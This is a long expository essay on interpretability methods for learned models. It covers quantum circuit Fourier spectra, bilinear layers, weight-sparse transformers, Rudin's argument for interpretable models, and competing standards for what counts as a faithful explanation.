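The model m + A cos x + B sin x also passes the first two tests, as do longer sums of waves in which training sets each coefficient separately. The inputs have an obvious meaning if x is, say, the time of day. Only some of the numbers can be read in a newer kind of Fourier model that comes from quantum computing.

A parameterised quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Some operations depend on the input x and others on trained angles θ, and the prediction is the average result of a measurement at the end. Schuld, Sweke and Meyer (2020), in *The effect of data encoding on the expressive power*, show that such a model has the form

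f_θ(x) = Σ_ω c_ω(θ) e^{iωx}

where e^{iωx} combines a cosine and a sine of frequency ω in one complex number. The operation that encodes x multiplies each component of the quantum state by a factor e^{−iλx}, and the possible values of λ are fixed properties of that operation, its eigenvalues. The measurement multiplies pairs of components in a way that subtracts one exponent from the other. The output can therefore contain only frequencies that are differences between eigenvalues, or between sums of them if the circuit encodes x more than once.

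An ordinary rotation of one qubit has eigenvalues ½ and −½, so the only differences between them are −1, 0 and 1. A circuit that encodes x once in this way can compute only functions of the form A sin(x + B) + C, however many qubits and trained operations surround the encoding. With r encodings of x, a circuit can use frequencies up to r. Schuld and colleagues trained a small circuit with one encoding on a function with frequency 1, which it fitted easily. When they doubled the scale of the input, the circuit could no longer fit the function. It also failed to fit a function with frequencies 1 and 2.

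The available frequencies can thus be read from the circuit's design before training starts. If the design rules out frequency 2, the learned function cannot contain it, so there is no need to compute a spectrum to check. *Beyond Gates* (2026) finds that this holds even when training adjusts the control pulses behind the trained operations, since the pulses can change only the coefficients. *Fourier Analysis of Parametrized Interactive Quantum Classifiers* (2026) describes exceptions, in which training also adjusts the encoding and therefore the frequencies.

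The trained angles are much harder to read. Suppose a circuit rotates one qubit by a trained angle a, then by x, then by another trained angle b, always around the same axis. Its output is cos(x + a + b). The angles 0.3 and 0.5 give the same function as 0 and 0.8, so the function does not determine either angle. In larger circuits, each coefficient c_ω is a sum of products that involve every trained operation, so the angles have no fixed role.

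An analyst can still calculate the coefficients. For whole-number frequencies up to r, the outputs at 2r + 1 evenly spaced inputs are enough, although a real quantum computer gives only estimates of these outputs. The coefficients determine the function completely, but there can be very many of them. Strobl, Sahin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fourier Fingerprints of Ansatzes in Quantum Machine Learning* that the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of qubits, whereas the number of trained angles must grow much more slowly for training to remain practical. Many coefficients therefore depend on the same angles, and training cannot set them independently.

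Strobl and colleagues measured this dependence by choosing the angles at random many times and calculating how strongly the coefficients varied together. In six-qubit circuits, the average correlation ranged from 0.005 to 0.32, depending on the design. Circuits with lower correlations were better at learning random Fourier series with one input. Correlation also affects interpretation. A large coefficient at frequency 5 accurately describes the learned function, but it may be there only because the circuit could not produce the wave it needed at frequency 2 without it.

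### Bilinear layers

In a bilinear layer, too, the trained weights are hard to read individually but combine into numbers that are easier to read. A standard feed-forward layer applies a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, to each neuron. A bilinear layer instead computes two weighted sums of its inputs for each neuron and multiplies them. If the weights are the vectors w and v, the neuron computes

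(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

This is a quadratic form, meaning a matrix gives the coefficient of every product of two inputs. The matrix wvᵀ contains one number for x₁x₂ and another for x₂x₁. Only their sum affects the output, so we can replace both with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric.

The formula (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) is a bilinear neuron with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). The matrix wvᵀ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Averaging the entries −1 and 1 off the diagonal gives 0, so the symmetric matrix is

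Q = diag(1, −1)

This is x₁² − x₂² in matrix form. The weights (2, 2) and (½, −½) give the same Q, since the factors of 2 and ½ cancel. A quadratic function has only one symmetric matrix, so the function uniquely determines Q, though not the weights. However, Q describes only the function and not the program that computes it, since both programs for x₁² − x₂² have the same Q.

A real layer has hundreds of neurons and inputs, which makes the matrix too large to take in. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose an output of interest, add up the neurons' matrices with the weights that lead to that output, and split the total into eigenvectors:

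xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector vᵢ is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue λᵢ determines how strongly a match with the pattern raises or lowers the output. For diag(1, −1), the patterns are x₁ alone, with eigenvalue 1, and x₂ alone, with eigenvalue −1. The calculation uses no data, and it is exact if it keeps every eigenvector.

Pearce and colleagues applied this to networks with a single bilinear layer that recognise handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digit. For the digit 5, two of them detected the horizontal stroke at the top and two detected the lower part. The top eigenvectors of networks from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 means identical patterns). Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. In networks trained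 without added noise, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The researchers used these patterns to design masks that made the network misread other digits as a 3, without running the network to design them.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. A network had to answer "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. One eigenvalue dominated, and its eigenvector was the hidden picture. An earlier team had solved the same puzzle for a conventional network, but needed the training data, a hint and several insights. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network because their method does not work on the conventional network.

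Eigenvectors are not always the simplest description. Written in terms of its eigenvectors, the function x₁x₂ becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², which looks like two detectors although the matrix has just one interaction. Eigenvectors are also not unique when two eigenvalues are equal. For example, x₁² + x₂² can also be written as ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)².

In a deep language model, the inputs and outputs of a layer are internal vectors with no obvious meaning, so the third test fails. Pearce and colleagues got around this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to split internal activity into more meaningful features. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found from a layer's weights that features for words like "not" interact with features for negative words to promote words like "good". The two leading eigenvectors give a fair approximation of the output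 feature, with a correlation of 0.66 when it is active. The researchers picked this example by hand. The result also depends on data, because the autoencoders learned their features from the model's activity on text.

Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as commonly used layers with equal training time, and a marginally worse loss with equal data. However, a transformer with bilinear layers still has attention, and stacking two bilinear layers produces products of four inputs, so having a simple matrix for each layer does not give a simple formula for the whole model.

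### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to make a transformer easier to read is to remove most of its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

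They tested the models on 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar loss on code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

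The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. A circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model fail to detect that it is inside a nested list. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the circuit than a plausible diagram, and it also suggests that the dense models work in a similar way.

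Researchers still had to work out what these circuits do. They chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a working day on each circuit, using ablations and other interventions to check their descriptions. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but also presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the model's true computations. Such a mismatch is possible because the search can select any small set of parts that gets the task right while the rest is frozen, even if the full model gets its answer another way.

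A more direct test of readable parameters examines one weight at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a weight in a feed-forward layer to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passes if keeping the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only where the rule does not apply recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since otherwise "always" would pass.

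| Share of nonzero weights with a good rule | Text used to write the rule | New text | Robust over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples of text is reliably high. The paper's abstract states that 12 to 31% of weights in sparse models are interpretable, which matches none of the columns. Both ends of that range lie between the robust rates and the rates on new text, and the paper does not explain how it calculated them. The robust rates are the safest to use, although they also depend on the method. In a less strict version of the test, using a different language model to write the rules changed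 the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but sparse models always had higher rates than dense ones.

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the title of a 2026 conference listing of this work, is true mainly of the weights that are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count a zero weight as trivially interpretable, and about 99% of the weights in Gao's model are zero. These zeros are still informative, because a zero weight guarantees that one part of the network does not feed directly into another. In a dense model, by contrast, two features can have a sizeable weight between them even if they never interact on real text. But 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model still lack a robust rule. Some may follow rules too complicated for the test, which was limited to nearby words.

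Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that even a successful rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. They needed ablations, sample texts and a second language model to find the rule. Weight sparsity makes parameters easier to interpret after training, but it does not make them statements the way a linear coefficient is.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. They do not expect sparse training to produce leading models, and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same research, calls the computation needed for training "a terrible cost".

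### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for choosing readable models from the start. Rudin defines interpretable models more broadly than the three tests above, including any model whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. She stresses that the right constraint depends on the field.

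Rudin starts by claiming that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user does not know which cases those are. This argument is convincing if an explanation is, as Rudin means it, a second model that imitates the first, but it does not cover every post-hoc analysis. The matrix Q is an exact restatement of a bilinear neuron, and SHAP values are the exact terms of an additive model. Rudin could answer that these models were already interpretable, but someone still had to do the calculation that made them interpretable.

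Rudin then argues that an explanation can misdescribe a model even when its predictions match the model's. For example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. It found that race had an effect and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on factors like age and criminal history, but nonlinearly. Race could then improve the linear fit because it is correlated with those factors. Observational SHAP values have the same problem when they credit a feature the model doesn't use.

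Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. For one image classifier, the maps of important regions for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, so they showed which parts of the image mattered but not why the network scored one label higher than the other. Attention maps of text have the same limitation.

None of this would settle the matter if readable models were much less accurate. Rudin claims that they usually are not, provided that the data come as a table of meaningful features. Her main example is a model from an algorithm called CORELS, which predicts arrest within two years if at least one of these rules applies:

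- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the predictions to be worth including. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that with so many factors, a 1% rate of typing errors would put a mistake in more than half of all forms. In another project, on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other, and understanding the model helped her team find errors in the data.

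The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin writes that COMPAS itself would be interpretable if its formula were public. But she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones. Bordt and von Luxburg's results mostly support her. On four small data sets, additive models without interactions did fairly well against boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On the more complex data, though, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate.

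For language, however, the evidence suggests that readable models are at a disadvantage. It is small for bilinear layers, which are only partly readable, and very large for weight-sparse transformers. The effect of a built-in form depends heavily on whether it suits the task. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) forced the internal vectors of small transformers to have a fixed length. On modular addition and multiplication, the networks then learned the general rule from the start instead of memorising first. On a task that combines two rearrangements of five objects, where the order matters, networks with the same constraint could not handle unseen cases in any run. The constraint was meant to speed up learning, but a form chosen for readability carries the same risk.

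Rudin's condition that features be meaningful also excludes many of the problems for which people use neural networks. A linear model that takes a photograph as input has an exact coefficient for every pixel, but a person may learn nothing useful from reading them. Rudin argues that image models can still have some interpretable structure without losing accuracy, for instance by comparing parts of a new image with known cases. Such a model is only partly readable, because the network that measures similarity remains opaque.

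Her conclusion is therefore limited to high-stakes decisions. She suggests a possible rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her argument is strong for parole or credit, where the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person, but it gives no reason to expect that an interpretable model could replace a large language model.

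### Equally accurate models that disagree

The parameters of a readable model show exactly how it makes predictions, but another model with nearly the same accuracy may have very different parameters. This happens easily when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome is ½x₁ + ½x₂ plus noise with variance 1. A model with the correct coefficients has an average squared error of 1. A model that uses only x₁, with a coefficient of 1, has an error of 1.025, and so does the equivalent model that uses only x₂. All three models can be read directly, but their coefficients imply different conclusions about which features matter.

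Choosing the most accurate model does not reliably solve this. With 100 training examples, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.32, so a linear regression could easily estimate 0.2 and 0.8 when the true values are ½ and ½. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 0.10, so the data determine the features' combined effect fairly precisely, but not how to divide it between them. A lasso, which is easier to read because it uses fewer features, will often drop one of the two, as it did with correlated genes.

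Rudin's main example is similar. The CORELS rules depend heavily on prior offences, whereas she reports that COMPAS does not seem to depend heavily on past criminal history. The two have similar error rates in Broward County, but a judge who read both would get different accounts of what makes a person a risk.

Either model can still be read to explain its own predictions. A defendant whom the CORELS list classifies as high-risk is entitled to know which rule applied, and that rule is the true reason for the prediction even if another model would have used a different one. But the rule is not necessarily a discovery about crime, because different functions can fit the same data set. The uniqueness test guarantees only that each function has one set of coefficients.

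### From the model to the world

Like Gambhir and colleagues, Rudin separates explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works. The rule about men aged 18 to 20 describes the CORELS model exactly. It does not show that youth causes crime, or even that young men commit more of it, because the model predicts arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

An accurate description of a model can reveal a flaw when it would be absurd as a claim about the world. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. A readable model with a large coefficient for that word would have exposed the problem immediately, because the word clearly doesn't cause illness. Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have revealed it too. Readers are more likely to be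 misled when the coefficient belongs to a plausible cause, such as a treatment or a habit, because they have no obvious reason to suspect that it may be a proxy for something else.

Reading the parameters more accurately cannot remove this risk, because the model does not contain the missing information. In the example with correlated features, the three models predict that raising x₁ by one unit, with x₂ unchanged, will raise the outcome by ½, 1 or not at all. To find out which is right, someone has to change x₁ in the world without changing x₂, or have good reason to believe the data already contain the equivalent of such an experiment.

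## What counts as an explanation of a learned function

People can agree on a model's SHAP values and still disagree about whether they explain the model. For example, XOR and the average of two features have the same SHAP values at (1, 1). Whether those values explain XOR depends on what an explanation has to do. Different researchers expect an explanation to answer a stated question, match the model's outputs, match its internal steps, hold up when someone intervenes on the model, or do better than the same analysis of a random network.

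### Answering a stated question

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that post-hoc explanations are statistics. The mean reduces a data set to one number, and a statistic of a function reduces a function to a few numbers. Its general form is

F(f, D, x)

where f is the function, D is a distribution of inputs and x is the input to explain. SHAP values have this form, and so do slopes, error rates and measures of fairness.

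Bordt and colleagues argue that a statistic has an interpretation only if it captures an intuitive concept and the connection between the two is clear. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would alter the prediction, easily meets both conditions because people do ask what would have to be different. People can still misread a statistic that has a clear interpretation. For example, scientists often mistake a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

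This view is attractive because it replaces a vague question with a manageable one. Two data sets can have the same mean without making the mean a bad summary, and a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median is better would make no sense. Similarly, x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 can have the same SHAP values without that being a flaw in the method. The user needs to know which questions the values can answer.

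Bordt and colleagues nevertheless criticize feature attribution harshly. Its many methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but they give very different results, so they can't all capture the same concept. By contrast, several independent definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent. Another way to justify a statistic is to list the properties that any answer should have and prove that only one formula has them. Shapley's uniqueness theorem does this only for a given value function, which the analyst must choose. After that choice, a SHAP value has an exact meaning. On this view, SHAP needs a better label than "importance" but is not defective.

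This standard may be too easy to meet, since we can invent a question to fit any number. Bordt and colleagues can reply that the question must come first and must be one people have. SHAP probably doesn't meet that condition, because few people want to know an average over all the orders in which features could be added.

The definition also leaves out mechanisms. The two programs for x₁² − x₂² compute the same f, so every statistic of f is the same for both. An attention map can differ between models that compute the same function, so strictly it is not a statistic of a function. Bordt and colleagues allow for such cases in a footnote by letting F depend on the network's parameters.

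### Matching the outputs

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps.

Anyone who can run the model can check behavioural faithfulness, and the model affects people through its outputs. A bank customer with a simple rule that reproduces every decision knows what to expect, however the model works internally.

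But different steps can produce the same outputs. A table of 12,769 sums would be behaviourally faithful to the modular addition network that Nanda's group studied, although the network contains no such table. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) write in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that post-hoc methods typically aim for behavioural faithfulness, with explanations that correlate with a model's "data-local surface behaviour". This is a familiar criticism of SHAP, but "correlate" here refers to agreement between the explanation and the model's outputs, not to an association between features in the data.

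Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading, because behaviour is evidence about mechanisms. Edge cases and patterns of error can point to a particular algorithm. For example, the weight-sparse transformer fails to notice nesting in long lists, as researchers predicted from its circuit. Other mechanisms could produce the same error, though, so such evidence rules out some candidates but rarely leaves only one.

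### Matching the steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by treating an explanation as an algorithm with its own intermediate values. The explanation is faithful, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that its values at each layer closely match the model's activations there. The best argument for this standard, which is stricter than matching outputs alone, is that researchers can check outputs only on the inputs they try. If they have the steps right, they can also work out what the model will do on other inputs, including where it will fail.

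One difficulty is that layers need not match natural steps, since a network can spread one step over several layers or fit several steps into one, as Gauderis and colleagues, who include Ayonrinde, point out. Another is that the definition treats more detail as better, without limit. A complete printout of the network's calculations matches every activation, but people would learn little from it.

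Gauderis and colleagues propose a different test. The analyst divides the model into parts and describes each part in terms people understand. Someone else must be able to rebuild each part from its description, to within an error ε. The description "a mathematical function" is true but fails this test. Among the descriptions that pass, the shortest is best, which rules out the printout.

Anyone who can rebuild all the parts exactly can also rebuild the whole, so Gauderis and colleagues say that this compositional faithfulness covers both other kinds. The claim needs more care when the parts are rebuilt only to within a tolerance, because later parts can amplify a small error. If each of ten later parts doubles its input, an error of 0.01 in the first part grows to about 10 at the output.

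A more serious problem is that Gauderis and colleagues also let the analyst restructure the model into simpler parts to find shorter descriptions, provided that its function stays the same. Someone who rewrites (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) as x₁² − x₂² can describe every part of the new version perfectly, but the original model never squares anything. Unless the analyst also checks the new version against the original activations, the result may describe the learned function exactly but get the mechanism wrong.

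### Surviving intervention

An explanation can also list real internal quantities that don't affect the model's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, therefore set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property. The pattern must contain information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible to mislead the model by inserting the pattern into another run. A probe that finds a jet's mass in a physics network establishes only the first condition.

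Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from single properties to whole algorithms. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation. For a network, there must be a translation from its states and interventions to those of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm under it.

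A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this works. The inputs x₁ to x₄ are zeros and ones. The algorithm asks whether x₁ = x₂ and whether x₃ = x₄, and returns "true" if the two answers agree. The network has four hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Its output is |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|, where 0 means "true". The translation takes h₁ = h₂ to mean that x₁ = x₂, and h₃ = h₄ to mean that x₃ = x₄. To test it, we copy the first comparison from one run into another:

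| Run | x₁ = x₂? | x₃ = x₄? | Algorithm | h₁ to h₄ | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | yes | no | false | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 (false) |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | no | yes | false | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 (false) |
| First run, with the first comparison from the second | no | no | true | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 (true) |

For every such swap, the network changes its answer exactly as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps for which this happens is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

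A second algorithm checks whether x₁ = x₃ and whether x₂ = x₄. It computes the same function, since both algorithms return "true" whenever the number of ones is even, but it fails the test. For the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), all four hidden units are 0, so copying units from one run to the other changes nothing. In the second algorithm, copying the answer to "x₁ = x₃?" from the second run into the first changes the result from true to false. Swaps can therefore distinguish two algorithms that cannot be distinguished by comparing outputs or SHAP values.

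### When every algorithm fits

In real networks, a quantity rarely has its own set of units. Researchers therefore apply a reversible function φ to the hidden state, swap some of the resulting coordinates between runs, and then undo φ. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. The strength of the test's evidence depends on which functions φ is allowed to be.

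Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that stores whether x₁ = x₂ and the final answer, then copies the final answer to its output. It never stores whether x₃ = x₄, but anyone can work that out from the two stored values. A reversible translation can therefore present this system as one that makes two comparisons and then combines them. Philosophers met a similar difficulty when they tried to say what it takes for a physical system to run a program. Early accounts required only some mapping between the system's states and the program's, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many that this was not enough.

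Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a result of this kind for neural networks. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- The state of each layer identifies the input uniquely.
- In each layer, every possible output has some state that would produce it.
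- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The second and third assumptions make the match possible. Under the second, the hidden state identifies the input, so φ can in effect look up what the algorithm would compute for that input. After a swap, undoing φ only has to produce some state that leads to the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. φ then does the algorithm's computation, rather than the network. This does not work for the network with four hidden units, because its hidden layer has the same state for (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which violates the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

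Their experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With a flexible φ, this algorithm matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. In another experiment, the researchers trained a three-layer network on the equality task from the table above, with a list of four numbers in place of each x. The match was almost perfect in every layer when φ was flexible, but became much worse in the third layer when φ was linear. With a flexible φ, the match exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

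The usual way to make the test meaningful again is to assume that networks store information linearly and allow only a linear φ. In the task with two people, linear matches improved during training roughly as the model itself did, as they should in a meaningful test. But Sutter and colleagues cannot justify the assumption in general, and they cite evidence that some networks store some information nonlinearly. One can also require φ to work on new kinds of input. A flexible φ failed when they tested it on names that were not in its training data.

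Either way, the conclusion now depends on an assumption about how networks of this kind usually work. Under the definition of a direct statement given at the start, a match found this way is an inference. It has the same logical form as a conclusion drawn from a glance at a heat map, though the evidence for it is much better.

Even linear maps can mislead an analyst about which features a model uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose this neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A sentence about a man then has the state (−3, −1), and one about a woman has (3, −1). If we replace the first state's component along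 the diagonal (1, 1) with the second's, the first state becomes (0, 2). The value that controls the verb is now positive, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". An analyst who looked only at the swap would conclude that gender determines the verb, although the model never uses gender.

The researchers also found such parasite features in trained language models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A defender of causal abstraction can ask how we know that two directions are unrelated in a real network, where nobody has added an inert neuron. The researchers concede that unrelatedness is hard to define and offer only conditions that should usually be enough. Their warning applies most strongly when the directions have been trained until the swaps work, as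 in Juan and colleagues' study of addition in Gemma. Nanda's group took its ten directions from the output weights, so it could not fit them to the test in this way.

A high score also needs a stated scope. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) notes that agreement under intervention does not by itself establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is located. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds that a score holds only for a particular distribution of inputs and interventions. For example, a score from a mild test that swaps each variable with a probability of 0.1 supports a different claim from a score from a severe test that uses a probability of 0.5. Scores also have sampling error, which the paper's simplest formula puts at a 95% margin of about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps. That formula no longer applies if researchers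 keep checking the results and stop when they like them.

### Doing better than a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, some of them seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and proposes running every analysis on networks that cannot contain the mechanism being studied.

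Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a classifier. Julius Adebayo and others reported in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the network's weights are randomized. If a map looks much the same once everything the network learned has been removed, its appearance cannot be evidence of what the network learned. *Dead Salmons* collects similar findings for other methods. Probes recover information from random embeddings with high accuracy, sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable features in random transformers, and researchers have found both circuits and causal abstractions in random networks.

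To turn this into a test, the researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and counts how many random versions score at least as well. If this number is k, then

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is about 0.01.

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to linear probes. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers. A third experiment used the activity of a small language model to predict the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the final trained layers did clearly better than the control.

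An explanation can fail this test and still be true. Random layers preserve much of the information in the words, so a probe that finds that information is correct, as *Dead Salmons* accepts for parts of speech. Exact SHAP values for a random network are also correct, since they describe the random function it computes. But an explanation that fails the test is no evidence of anything training has added, which is usually what people want to know. *Dead Salmons* recommends choosing the control to fit the question. For example, scrambling only some of the layers tests what those layers contribute. Fu and colleagues used a similar control when they trained a model on randomly drawn numbers and still found the Fourier peaks.

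### One explanation or many

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation has something definite to match, which they call the ur-explanation. This is the ideal account of a model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure, and they argue that it is unique. They support this view partly with an argument from the philosophy of science. The success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true, and likewise the success of neural networks on new data would be a miracle if their internal structure did not roughly correspond to the world. This is a good reason to think that there is real structure to find, but it does not by itself show that only one description of that structure is correct. Networks with the same success can also differ in structure, as the clock and pizza algorithms do at least in principle.

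*Dead Salmons* uses a tiny system to show that more than one explanation may fit the evidence. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose an explanation is a list of the parts that matter, and we test it by setting all other parts to 0. Then "A", "B" and "A and B" all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't help, because "A" and "B" are equally short and the system treats them alike. But if we keep X at 0 and set A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out "B" alone. Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A" alone in the same way, which leaves only "A and B".

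In this case, more interventions make the explanation unique. But it is difficult to know which interventions to try in a large network with many redundant paths. *Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit their evidence when they cannot separate them. This should also suit someone who believes in a single true algorithm, because they need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

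Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is the only real one. Which level matters depends on whether someone wants to control a model's outputs, detect deception or understand how it generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best description depends on the reader's concepts and goals, but they think the target of explanation is unique.

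Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the dependence on level more precise. They define interpretations at a chosen level of abstraction and call two of them equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They then estimate whether two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. To test the method, they wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. On a scale where 1 means the method cannot distinguish two groups of models, models using different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other. Models using any of the four sorting algorithms scored 0.01 on average against models using either of the two counting algorithms. Models may therefore share a mechanism to different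 degrees.

On the pragmatic view, what counts as an explanation depends partly on the user's purpose. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation is valuable only if its recipients can understand it and act on it. The paper treats faithfulness as usually necessary but not sufficient, since a correct explanation can be too coarse to help. Rudin, who otherwise prefers models that need no separate explanation, is a co-author.

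People can find a false explanation useful, or at least think they do. A chief engineer who wrongly concluded from a SHAP plot that introducing bugs would raise sales would still have called the plot helpful. A survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives some grounds for this worry. Of 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, 76.5% said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small, and the reported benefits may be real.

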